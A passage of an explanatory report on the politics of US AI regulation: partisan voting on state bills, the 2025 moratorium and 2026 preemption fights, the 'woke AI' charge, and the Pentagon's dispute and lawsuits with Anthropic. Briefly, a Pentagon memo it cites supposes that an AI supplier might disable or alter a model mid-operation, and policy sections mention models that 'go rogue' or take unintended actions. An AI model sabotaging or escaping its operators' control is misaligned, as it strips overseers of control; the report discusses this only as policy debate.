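Colorado's two votes fit the same pattern. The vote on insurers' algorithms followed straight party lines, while the vote on facial recognition was bipartisan. Jacobson and colleagues point out that the two bills also drew different witnesses. At the insurance hearings, insurers and chambers of commerce faced twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, and no academics testified. At the facial recognition hearings, six academics spoke or wrote in favor of the limits, which may have made it easier for Republicans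 to vote yes. The subject may matter more, though, because the facial recognition limits restrained government bodies such as police and schools, while the insurance law restrained private companies.

### The study of 32 roll calls

Political scientists have also looked at larger samples, since a handful of well-known bills may not be representative. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) started with 181 state AI bills introduced between 2018 and 2022, only 27 of which were enacted. They found 32 roll calls, with more than 1,700 individual votes, and two people sorted the bills by subject. Bills that protected the public from misuse of AI or from discrimination counted as consumer protection. The rest mostly promoted research or economic growth, such as a Utah initiative to bring universities and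 companies together.

Republicans were 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote for consumer protection bills, after the researchers allowed for ideology, committee membership and conditions in each state. Conservative legislators of either party were also less likely to support these bills. On the other bills, including those that promoted AI, neither party nor ideology made a consistent difference, which suggests that the parties were not simply for and against the technology.

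The 16-point gap is between 99.8 percent support among Democrats and 84 percent among Republicans, so both parties mostly voted in favor. Bills that reach a final vote nearly always pass, and the most divisive ones may never get that far. The Republican average could reflect slight reluctance about every bill, or unanimous support for five bills out of six and unanimous opposition to the sixth. The case studies suggest a pattern closer to the second, with fierce opposition to a few bills and little to the rest.

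Parinandi and colleagues also found that AI votes became more partisan between 2019 and 2022, and that by 2022 they divided the parties more than the average vote on other subjects did. This finding is less certain, because with only 32 roll calls over four years, two or three contentious bills could produce the whole trend. The paper's printed formula for party division, read literally, also gives a perfect party-line vote the same score as a unanimous one. That is probably a typesetting error, and the estimate of 16 points doesn't depend on the formula.

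Party explained little about which states adopted AI laws. States where Democrats controlled the whole government were somewhat more likely to adopt them, but the evidence for this was weak. The governor's party, the legislature's average ideology and Trump's share of the vote did not predict adoption. States were less likely to pass AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high.

The study's age is a bigger problem. Its data end before ChatGPT had any effect on legislation, and Parinandi told the Niskanen Center that it was "already dated". In 2025 alone, 38 states enacted roughly 100 AI laws (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026, *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*). Tech Policy Press looked at bills from 43 states in the 2023 and 2024 sessions and described a familiar divide, with Republicans tending to favour minimal regulation and Democrats early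 rules with ethical safeguards. But the bills legislators write don't show how they vote on their colleagues' bills.

### What officials told researchers

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey that asked about AI, and 129 offices (about 2 percent) responded. About 65 percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI right away than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Similar majorities of Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (70 percent) called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

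Democrats and Republicans disagreed about methods. Among Democrats, 67 percent favored formal government regulation, compared with only 38 percent of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. The sample had only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so although the gap is probably real, it could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 points.

Larger surveys of local officials found much the same. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues asked elected officials of counties, towns and cities whether the government should regulate AI. They surveyed 524 officials in the spring of 2022 and another 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release.

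| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Gap (points) | 32 | 16 |

Support among Republicans rose by 25 points in a year, and the gap between the parties halved. But different people answered each year, and in the researchers' regression the difference between the parties' trends was not statistically significant. There is therefore stronger evidence that support rose in both parties than that the parties converged.

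The officials differed less about what AI would do. Of seventeen possible effects, from job losses to war between great powers, Republicans and Democrats gave significantly different answers about only two, physical health and quality of life, and those differences were less than 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The gap was about 0.7 points on whether to regulate AI at all, and about 0.6 on rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. The gaps were largest on the proposals least related to AI, at 1.3 points for higher corporate taxes and 1.7 for a universal basic income. The parties did not differ significantly on stricter data privacy rules.

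Local officials don't vote on state laws, and both surveys came before Trump returned to office and before the industry began spending heavily on state politics. A Republican who told a researcher in 2023 that the government should regulate AI could easily vote against a particular bill in 2026. But the surveys help explain the roll-call votes. Legislators who agree about the dangers of AI can all vote for a rule that requires openness or bans an obvious abuse. They can still split over a bill that requires employers or insurers to prove their systems are fair, because they have disagreed for decades about how far the state should supervise business.

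State legislators divide by party mainly on AI bills about discrimination, employment and the costs of data centers, and seldom on those about disclosure, impersonation or the protection of children. Bills on the most powerful models don't yet fit clearly into either group. Nearly all of California's Assembly Republicans withheld their votes from SB 1047, while most of New York's Republican senators supported the RAISE Act.

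## The attempt to block state AI laws

While state legislators were voting on these bills, Republican leaders in Congress and the Trump administration were seeking preemption, a federal rule that overrides or forbids state laws on the same matter. Congress has not passed such a rule, and Republican governors, attorneys general and senators helped to defeat the first attempt. The House and the Senate each voted once on that attempt, in 2025. Taken at face value, the House vote suggests that AI divides the parties completely, while the Senate vote suggests that it hardly divides them.

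### The House vote

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into H.R. 1, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", which also included Trump's tax cuts and immigration measures. Under the moratorium, no state or locality could "enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or automated decision systems, according to the bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. The ban covered existing and new laws on subjects including facial recognition, hiring, housing and government benefits. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that late changes exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties.

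The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, with no Democrat voting yes. *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025) describes the vote as largely party-line. But members were voting on Trump's whole domestic program, and some had not noticed the AI clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill but said in June that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no because of it. Had she done so, the bill would have failed by 214 to 215.

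### The Senate compromise and the 99–1 vote

Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority, and so without Democratic votes. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, such a bill may contain only provisions that affect taxes or spending, and a plain ban on state laws does neither. The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, therefore turned the ban into a condition for federal money. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that states would have to comply to get funds from a program to extend broadband access.

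Senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. According to Insurance Journal (2025), states that regulate AI would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure under the Senate version. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording still threatened the whole $42 billion broadband program. The difference mattered because many states could do without a share of the $500 million, but few could afford to lose their broadband money.

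Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. In late June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws, as Inside Privacy describes. But the exemptions did not protect a law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day after it became public, saying it could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She then joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium.

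The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1. Cruz voted to strike his own proposal. The only senator who voted to keep it was Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the budget bill as a whole.

By then the compromise had collapsed, and Republicans who had been ready to support it had little reason to go on record for a measure that would fail. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the amended version had momentum until Blackburn abandoned it. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes Cruz's admission that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". Cruz also said Trump had supported the five-year version. The 99–1 vote therefore can't show how many senators opposed preemption.

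The number of votes needed to defeat the moratorium gives a better estimate of Republican opposition. Republicans held 53 seats, and Democrats and their independent allies held 47. Democrats were united against the moratorium, so four Republican votes were enough to remove it. Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine sponsored the amendment to do so, and Josh Hawley of Missouri had publicly opposed the moratorium for weeks. The Markup (2025) puts the number of Republican dissenters at "a handful". Most of the other Republican senators never had to say whether they would have accepted a five-year moratorium.

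### Republican governors and attorneys general

Republican opposition was much larger outside the Senate. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who had been Trump's press secretary, led a letter from 17 of the 27 Republican governors then in office opposing the moratorium.

Forty attorneys general also opposed the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from Cantwell's side of the committee. The release doesn't list their parties, but at least 12 were Republicans, because Democrats held the office in only 22 states, and the District of Columbia and the five territories could have added at most six more signers. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress also opposed the moratorium.

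These officials had an interest in the outcome regardless of ideology, because a governor of either party loses power when Congress takes over a subject, and an attorney general loses laws to enforce. Republican senators also worried about the broadband grants and told colleagues that their own states had useful AI rules, Axios (2025) reported. In Texas, for example, the governor signed HB 149 on June 22, between the two votes. This Republican AI law had passed almost without opposition, and the House's moratorium would probably have suspended it.

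The governors also did not present themselves as rebels against Trump. PBS quotes Sanders calling the removal a "monumental win" for Republican governors and for Trump's own bill. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that Cruz blamed the defeat on China, California governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups that he said wanted to "mandate woke AI". He did not mention the Republican governors. His culture-war language fits the fourth claim's prediction but describes the defeat poorly, because the proposal failed for lack of Republican votes.

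### The arguments for and against one national rule

Supporters of preemption say that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Cruz at a hearing in May 2025 that it was "very difficult to imagine" how they would. The Washington Examiner counted about 1,000 AI bills pending or enacted in state legislatures that spring, though most state bills never become law. Supporters also say that conflicting state laws slow American companies in their competition with China.

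The China argument appeals most to Republicans, whose voters are also more likely than Democrats to stress competition with China. The argument is strongest against laws that change how companies build their models. It is much less relevant to laws on job interviews or on imitating a singer's voice. The House's moratorium would have blocked enforcement of both kinds of law.

Preemption is also supposed to help small firms, which may not be able to pay lawyers to track fifty legislatures as large companies can. Some Democrats find this persuasive. The office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, applies to startups and open-source developers as well as to the largest laboratories. Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, also supported a pause. But the burden on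 small firms is a weak argument against laws such as New York's RAISE Act, which apply only to the developers of the largest models.

Opponents on the right appeal to states' rights. Greene celebrated the Senate vote with the words "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now". Democrats seldom make that argument and talk instead about protecting consumers and workers. They also have a practical reason to want states left free to regulate, because Democratic legislatures were writing many of the stricter laws while Republicans controlled Washington. If Democrats held the White House and Congress, some in each party might change their view of how much power states should have.

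Child safety draws support from both parties, as it does in state legislatures. Parents whose children died because of online harms asked senators to remove the moratorium, and Blackburn cited protecting children as a reason for leaving the deal.

The most effective objection was that Congress had no rules of its own to replace the state laws it wanted to block. Blackburn said states must stay free to regulate AI until Congress passed national laws on children's safety and privacy, which she expected to preempt state rules. Cantwell also wanted a federal framework. Both therefore opposed preemption without a replacement, but neither ruled out preemption as part of a national law. This distinction also explains how several Democrats could sponsor bills to override some state laws a year later.

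### The renewed attempt and the executive order

In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding the block on state AI laws to the annual defense authorization, another bill that had to pass. Trump now backed the idea openly, calling on Congress to set one federal standard instead of fifty state ones. Sanders objected again, as did Hawley, Greene and Florida's governor Ron DeSantis, and 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing it. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defense bill was not the place for it.

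This failure is less informative about Republicans than the one in July. A defense bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could have blocked the provision even if every Republican had wanted it. The July attempt used reconciliation, which required no Democratic votes. But Republicans who objected in November were opposing something the president had publicly asked for, which few of them had clearly done in the summer.

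On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose part of their broadband money, a penalty Cruz had also tried to use. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consider federal standards that might override state ones. White House advisers, including David Sacks, were to draft a law for Congress that would leave alone state laws on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI. These exceptions addressed several objections Republicans had raised.

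An executive order directs federal agencies but can't repeal a state law. To have one struck down, the government must persuade a court that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested each federal move since the order, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The main test became Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems, which the order had singled out, and that dispute went to court.

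Such threats can still discourage legislators. The administration also used them on Republicans in Utah, who control both chambers of the legislature. In February 2026 the White House told leaders of the Utah Senate that it was categorically opposed to HB 286, a bill by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia that would have made frontier developers publish safety and child-protection plans. Democratic states were harder to deter, and Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in New York within two weeks of Trump's order.

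### Bargaining over preemption in 2026

The White House began to take the national security risks of AI seriously in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defense. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that administration officials had spent months dismissing those risks, and that their main response to AI had been to try to preempt state safety laws.

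Congress returned to preemption in June, this time with federal rules attached. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies and made developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks. In exchange, it would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, including California's rule on training data and part of its rule on watermarks for AI-generated content. States would have kept much of their power over how people use AI.

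House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that groups representing industry, labor and civil society all opposed it. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, liked its attention to catastrophic risk but told Roll Call, in an article carried by ArcaMax, that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because of the preemption.

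Trahan and Obernolte tried again in July with the FRONTIER Act, which had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. According to Trahan's office, preemption now covered only the catastrophic risks that the bill addressed, and left child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing to the states. This won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the June draft. It did not satisfy Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers had no way to report violations.

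According to Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, the part that remained would have given federal rules precedence over new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. California and New York had passed laws on incident reports and risk disclosures. States would have had little room to regulate the most dangerous systems more strictly than Congress did.

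Talks in the Senate were slower. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. The Republican leader John Thune was reportedly writing a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but by October 9 it still seemed far from agreement, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Democrats expected to win Congress in November, and some feared that Republicans would push through a bill they preferred in the last weeks of the old session. One candidate was the FRONTIER Act, which a Democrat had helped write.

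### The three bills of December 2026

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and other members of Congress have put forward two more proposals for frontier AI. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The same week, the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

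| Bill | Lead sponsors | What a developer must do | Who evaluates the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | Undergo evaluation, but meet no binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent organizations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Meet safety standards that the government sets | Government staff inside the companies |

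The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once.

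None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable, since the 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws and put nothing in their place. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that every state would get the federal protections and could add to them. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Jacobs's office, Maloy makes the more conservative case for the same clause, that it "leaves room for Utah and other states". Maloy represents Utah, where the White House had lobbied Republican legislators in February.

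Under a federal floor, companies would still have to follow stricter rules in any state that passed them, so they would not get the main thing they wanted from preemption. This may have lost the FRONTIER Act some Republican support. The July version had three Republican sponsors, including Obernolte, who has not signed on to the revised one, though Trahan says they are still talking. Because of the election, Democrats will control Congress from January, so they now have less reason to offer preemption, and Republicans have less power to insist on it.

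### Party and level of government

Democrats in Congress have mostly acted as a party on preemption. They voted together against the moratorium, and most of those who later considered overriding state laws would do so only in exchange for federal rules. Republicans have divided, mainly by the office they hold. Trump, Cruz and the House leadership wanted to stop the states, while most Republican governors, at least a dozen Republican attorneys general and a few Republican senators did not. State officials defend their powers on many subjects, so this split doesn't prove that Republicans in the states want strict AI laws. But the fight is not simply partisan, because a Republican president is threatening to sue states over their AI laws while Republican governors defend the right to pass them.

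The lead sponsors of the three bills on safety rules for frontier developers are four Democrats and one Republican. This suggests that the parties differ over how strict federal rules should be, much as they do among state and local officials, but it is weaker evidence about Republicans who have not been asked to vote. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue", and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran has urged his party to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

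The White House has also moved closer to the position of the bills' sponsors, despite its campaign against state laws. In October it created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. SB 1047 would have required such audits in California. Hashim and colleagues describe Schiff's licensing plan as a formal version of what the administration already does.

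None of the three bills has had a floor vote, so there is no roll call to show whether Congress as a whole divides by party on AI safety. Democrats will not be able to pass a law alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto whatever reaches him.

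## The "woke AI" charge and the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic

The Trump administration has openly used culture-war language in its dealings with the AI company Anthropic, whereas the fight over preemption has mostly been about federalism, business costs and China. The Anthropic case is therefore the best evidence for the fourth claim, that participants describe their opponents in culture-war terms. Officials first applied "woke" to chatbots' answers, then to state AI laws, and in February 2026 to Anthropic, after it refused to accept a contract term.

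### The July 2025 order

The "woke AI" charge began with a real failure in February 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot drew Vikings, popes and American founders as people of various races and both sexes. Google then suspended Gemini's generation of images of people. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), Trump's executive order of July 23, cites the episode without naming Google. It also describes one model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races, and another that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

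The order applies only to federal purchases and says the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market. Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Contracts must include both principles, and a company that loses a contract for breaking them must pay to remove its model.

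These terms are milder than the order's title. A company can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The order sets no test that a model must pass, and it allows exceptions for national security systems. The order's definition of diversity, equity and inclusion is more contentious, because it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", both of which social scientists study, among the concepts that distort AI. A model that accurately summarized their research might satisfy the first principle and still draw a complaint under the second.

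Trump also blamed the slant on hiring, complaining at the signing event that AI companies under Joe Biden "had to hire all woke people", The Verge reported.

### How researchers measure political slant

Researchers usually measure a model's political leanings with questionnaires written for people. One example is the Political Compass, which has 62 statements on subjects from taxes to the death penalty and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researcher puts each statement into a prompt that tells the model to choose one of the four answers, and usually repeats the question because a model can answer differently each time. Each answer earns points towards the left or the right, and the totals place the model on a map with an economic axis and a social one. Researchers can compare different companies' models by giving them the same test. In *The political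 preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 such tests to 24 chatbots, and most of the results fell left of center.

The Political Compass test's weak point is that it has no neutral answer, so a model that would normally decline or describe both sides has to pick one. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that models answered differently when they weren't forced to choose, and that rewording the instruction could also change the result. When the researchers let models write freely about the same statements, some took a different position from the one they had picked on the test. People usually ask a chatbot to explain a policy or draft a letter, not to rate how much it agrees with a statement, and the test is a poor guide to how it will handle those requests.

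For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had 10,007 Americans judge the answers for political slant, which gave 180,126 judgments. On 18 of the 30 questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Both Democrats and Republicans saw the slant, though Republicans thought it was larger. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

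Democrats also noticed the slant, so the complaint is hard to dismiss as partisan. But the study measured perceptions, and an accurate answer can look slanted to readers who have the facts wrong. A model that shared the average American's opinion on everything would not necessarily be neutral, either. Companies have released several generations of models since the study, so its ranking may no longer hold.

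Another approach is to test whether a model helps both sides equally. *Measuring political bias in Claude*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, used 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic policy and one for an essay defending the Republican alternative. A grading model then checked whether the two responses were equally thorough and willing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 (from Elon Musk's company xAI) 96, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 95, OpenAI's GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. Anthropic designed the test and used Claude as the main grader, so the small differences at the top mean little.

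### From the politics of staff to the politics of models

Trump was right that AI companies employ many people on the left. But if employees' politics determined how models answer, Google's and OpenAI's models should have a similar slant, because employees of both companies who donate to candidates mostly give to Democrats. Westwood and colleagues instead found that people perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models and the weakest in Google's, so the party employees support does not explain the difference.

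The owner's politics don't predict a model's slant either. Musk backed Trump and promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, but people judged xAI's models to have the second-strongest left-leaning slant. xAI's engineers may lean left, as donors at Musk's other companies do, so xAI is a better test of the owner's influence than of the staff's.

Staff could still have caused the models' shared leaning. Rozado found that base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as chatbots, scored close to the center. This suggests that the slant comes from the later training, when companies choose example answers and pay people to rate responses. But base models often answer questionnaires incoherently, and random answers also average out near the center. The text that models learn from, the raters' tastes and the company's written rules could all produce a left-leaning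 chatbot without any employee intending it. Rozado also moved a model's scores to the left or right by training it further on a modest amount of partisan text, so a company could change its model's slant without replacing its staff.

### David Sacks's accusations

Some of the administration's attacks on Anthropic were about regulation, not what its chatbot said. In October 2025, after its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of advanced AI, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups, and soon afterwards accused it of trying to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states such as California.

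These are separate charges. Regulatory capture means that a company shapes the rules to suit itself, usually by making it harder for smaller companies to compete. Anthropic had supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in a public reply that month that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. Such a law would do little to help a company trying to crush startups. Sacks could answer that one state law encourages others, and that those may not exempt small firms.

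The "woke" charge fits SB 53 even less well, because the law is about catastrophic risks and does not address racial or sexual bias. The administration had a clearer case against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, arguing that it would push developers to change accurate answers. Sacks's phrase covered both kinds of law.

Sacks singled out people who are mostly enthusiastic about technology, even though populists worried about jobs are far more hostile to the industry. Leicht argues that this choice was tactical, because the Republican Party has no effective altruists or "AI safety senators", which makes attacking them safe. Dismissing worries about jobs or children's mental health in the same way would have brought Sacks into conflict with powerful Republicans. Leicht also mentions old quarrels within Silicon Valley and the safety movement's own mistakes. On this account, the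 label depends more on whether a group lacks Republican allies than on how far left it is, and it should become less useful as Republicans take up AI safety themselves.

### The contract with the Pentagon

Anthropic was a major government supplier while Sacks was attacking it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this work. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. In August, a month after the executive order on "woke AI", Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced a deal to provide Claude to all three branches of government.

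The Pentagon's version of Claude had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, and its users could analyze foreign intelligence or carry out offensive cyber operations with it. Anthropic had always prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system would kill without a human making the decision. These limits were only written rules, since Anthropic could neither see what the military asked Claude nor shut the model off.

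In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

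Officials objected to any supplier restricting lawful military operations. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI include an "any lawful use" clause. The order appeared in a memo under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the military call them in real time whenever it needed an exception. Even someone with no interest in the culture war might find that arrangement unworkable in combat.

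Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to the court, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that the company was both dangerous and indispensable. Amodei answered publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The same day, Republican senator Thom Tillis said the Pentagon was handling the matter unprofessionally.

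### The orders of February 27

At 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed six months for agencies that needed time to replace it, such as the Pentagon. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and the people there "Leftwing nut jobs". Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour later, accusing the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" and of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense.

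By now "woke" referred to a company's refusal to sell its product on the customer's terms, and neither post complained about anything Claude had said. Both posts also argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military fights, an argument that doesn't depend on the "woke" label. Anthropic agreed that the government makes military decisions. The company disputed only whether it had to supply Claude for every lawful use.

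The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies cut Anthropic off within days, and over a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. OpenAI did, however, accept the principle that its technology could be used for all lawful purposes. In a memo to staff that leaked on March 4, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He wrote that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had stuck to its limits on the use of its AI.

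### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The first law lets the defense secretary keep a risky supplier out of national security systems. Anthropic challenged its use, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, in the federal district court in northern California. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged its use in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

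The government's reasons came from a four-page memo by Michael, dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He wrote that the danger had grown when the company insisted on its limits and began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". During the case, the government backed away from the claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

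Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee, blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled against the government on most claims on August 27. She found that officials had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. They had tolerated the same limits for about two years, and the day after Michael's superiors approved the designation, he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. He probably would not have written that if he had feared sabotage. Lin cited the "woke" and "effective altruism" remarks as evidence of motive, but she found that the retaliation was for public criticism, so a company run by conservatives could have been treated the same way for embarrassing the Pentagon.

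The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, contrasting a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. On September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the panel found "ample support" for the government. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility and that Hegseth had broken neither the 2018 law nor the Constitution.

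The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* notes that Trump appointed both Katsas and Neomi Rao, the other judge in the majority. George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, to the court. She disagreed with the majority over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

The organizations that filed briefs did not divide along party lines. The libertarian Cato Institute, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the tech right, supported Anthropic, as did the American Civil Liberties Union. So did Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan. Retired military officers, Catholic theologians, industry associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs on the same side. The America First Policy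 Institute, a pro-Trump group, says it filed the only brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argued on constitutional rather than cultural grounds that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but should not become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

### The export controls of June 2026

Although Trump had told the government never to do business with Anthropic again, his administration worked with the company on its Mythos model during the lawsuits. Anthropic briefed officials before announcing the model in April, and Amodei discussed it at the White House on April 17. Around that time, news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it.

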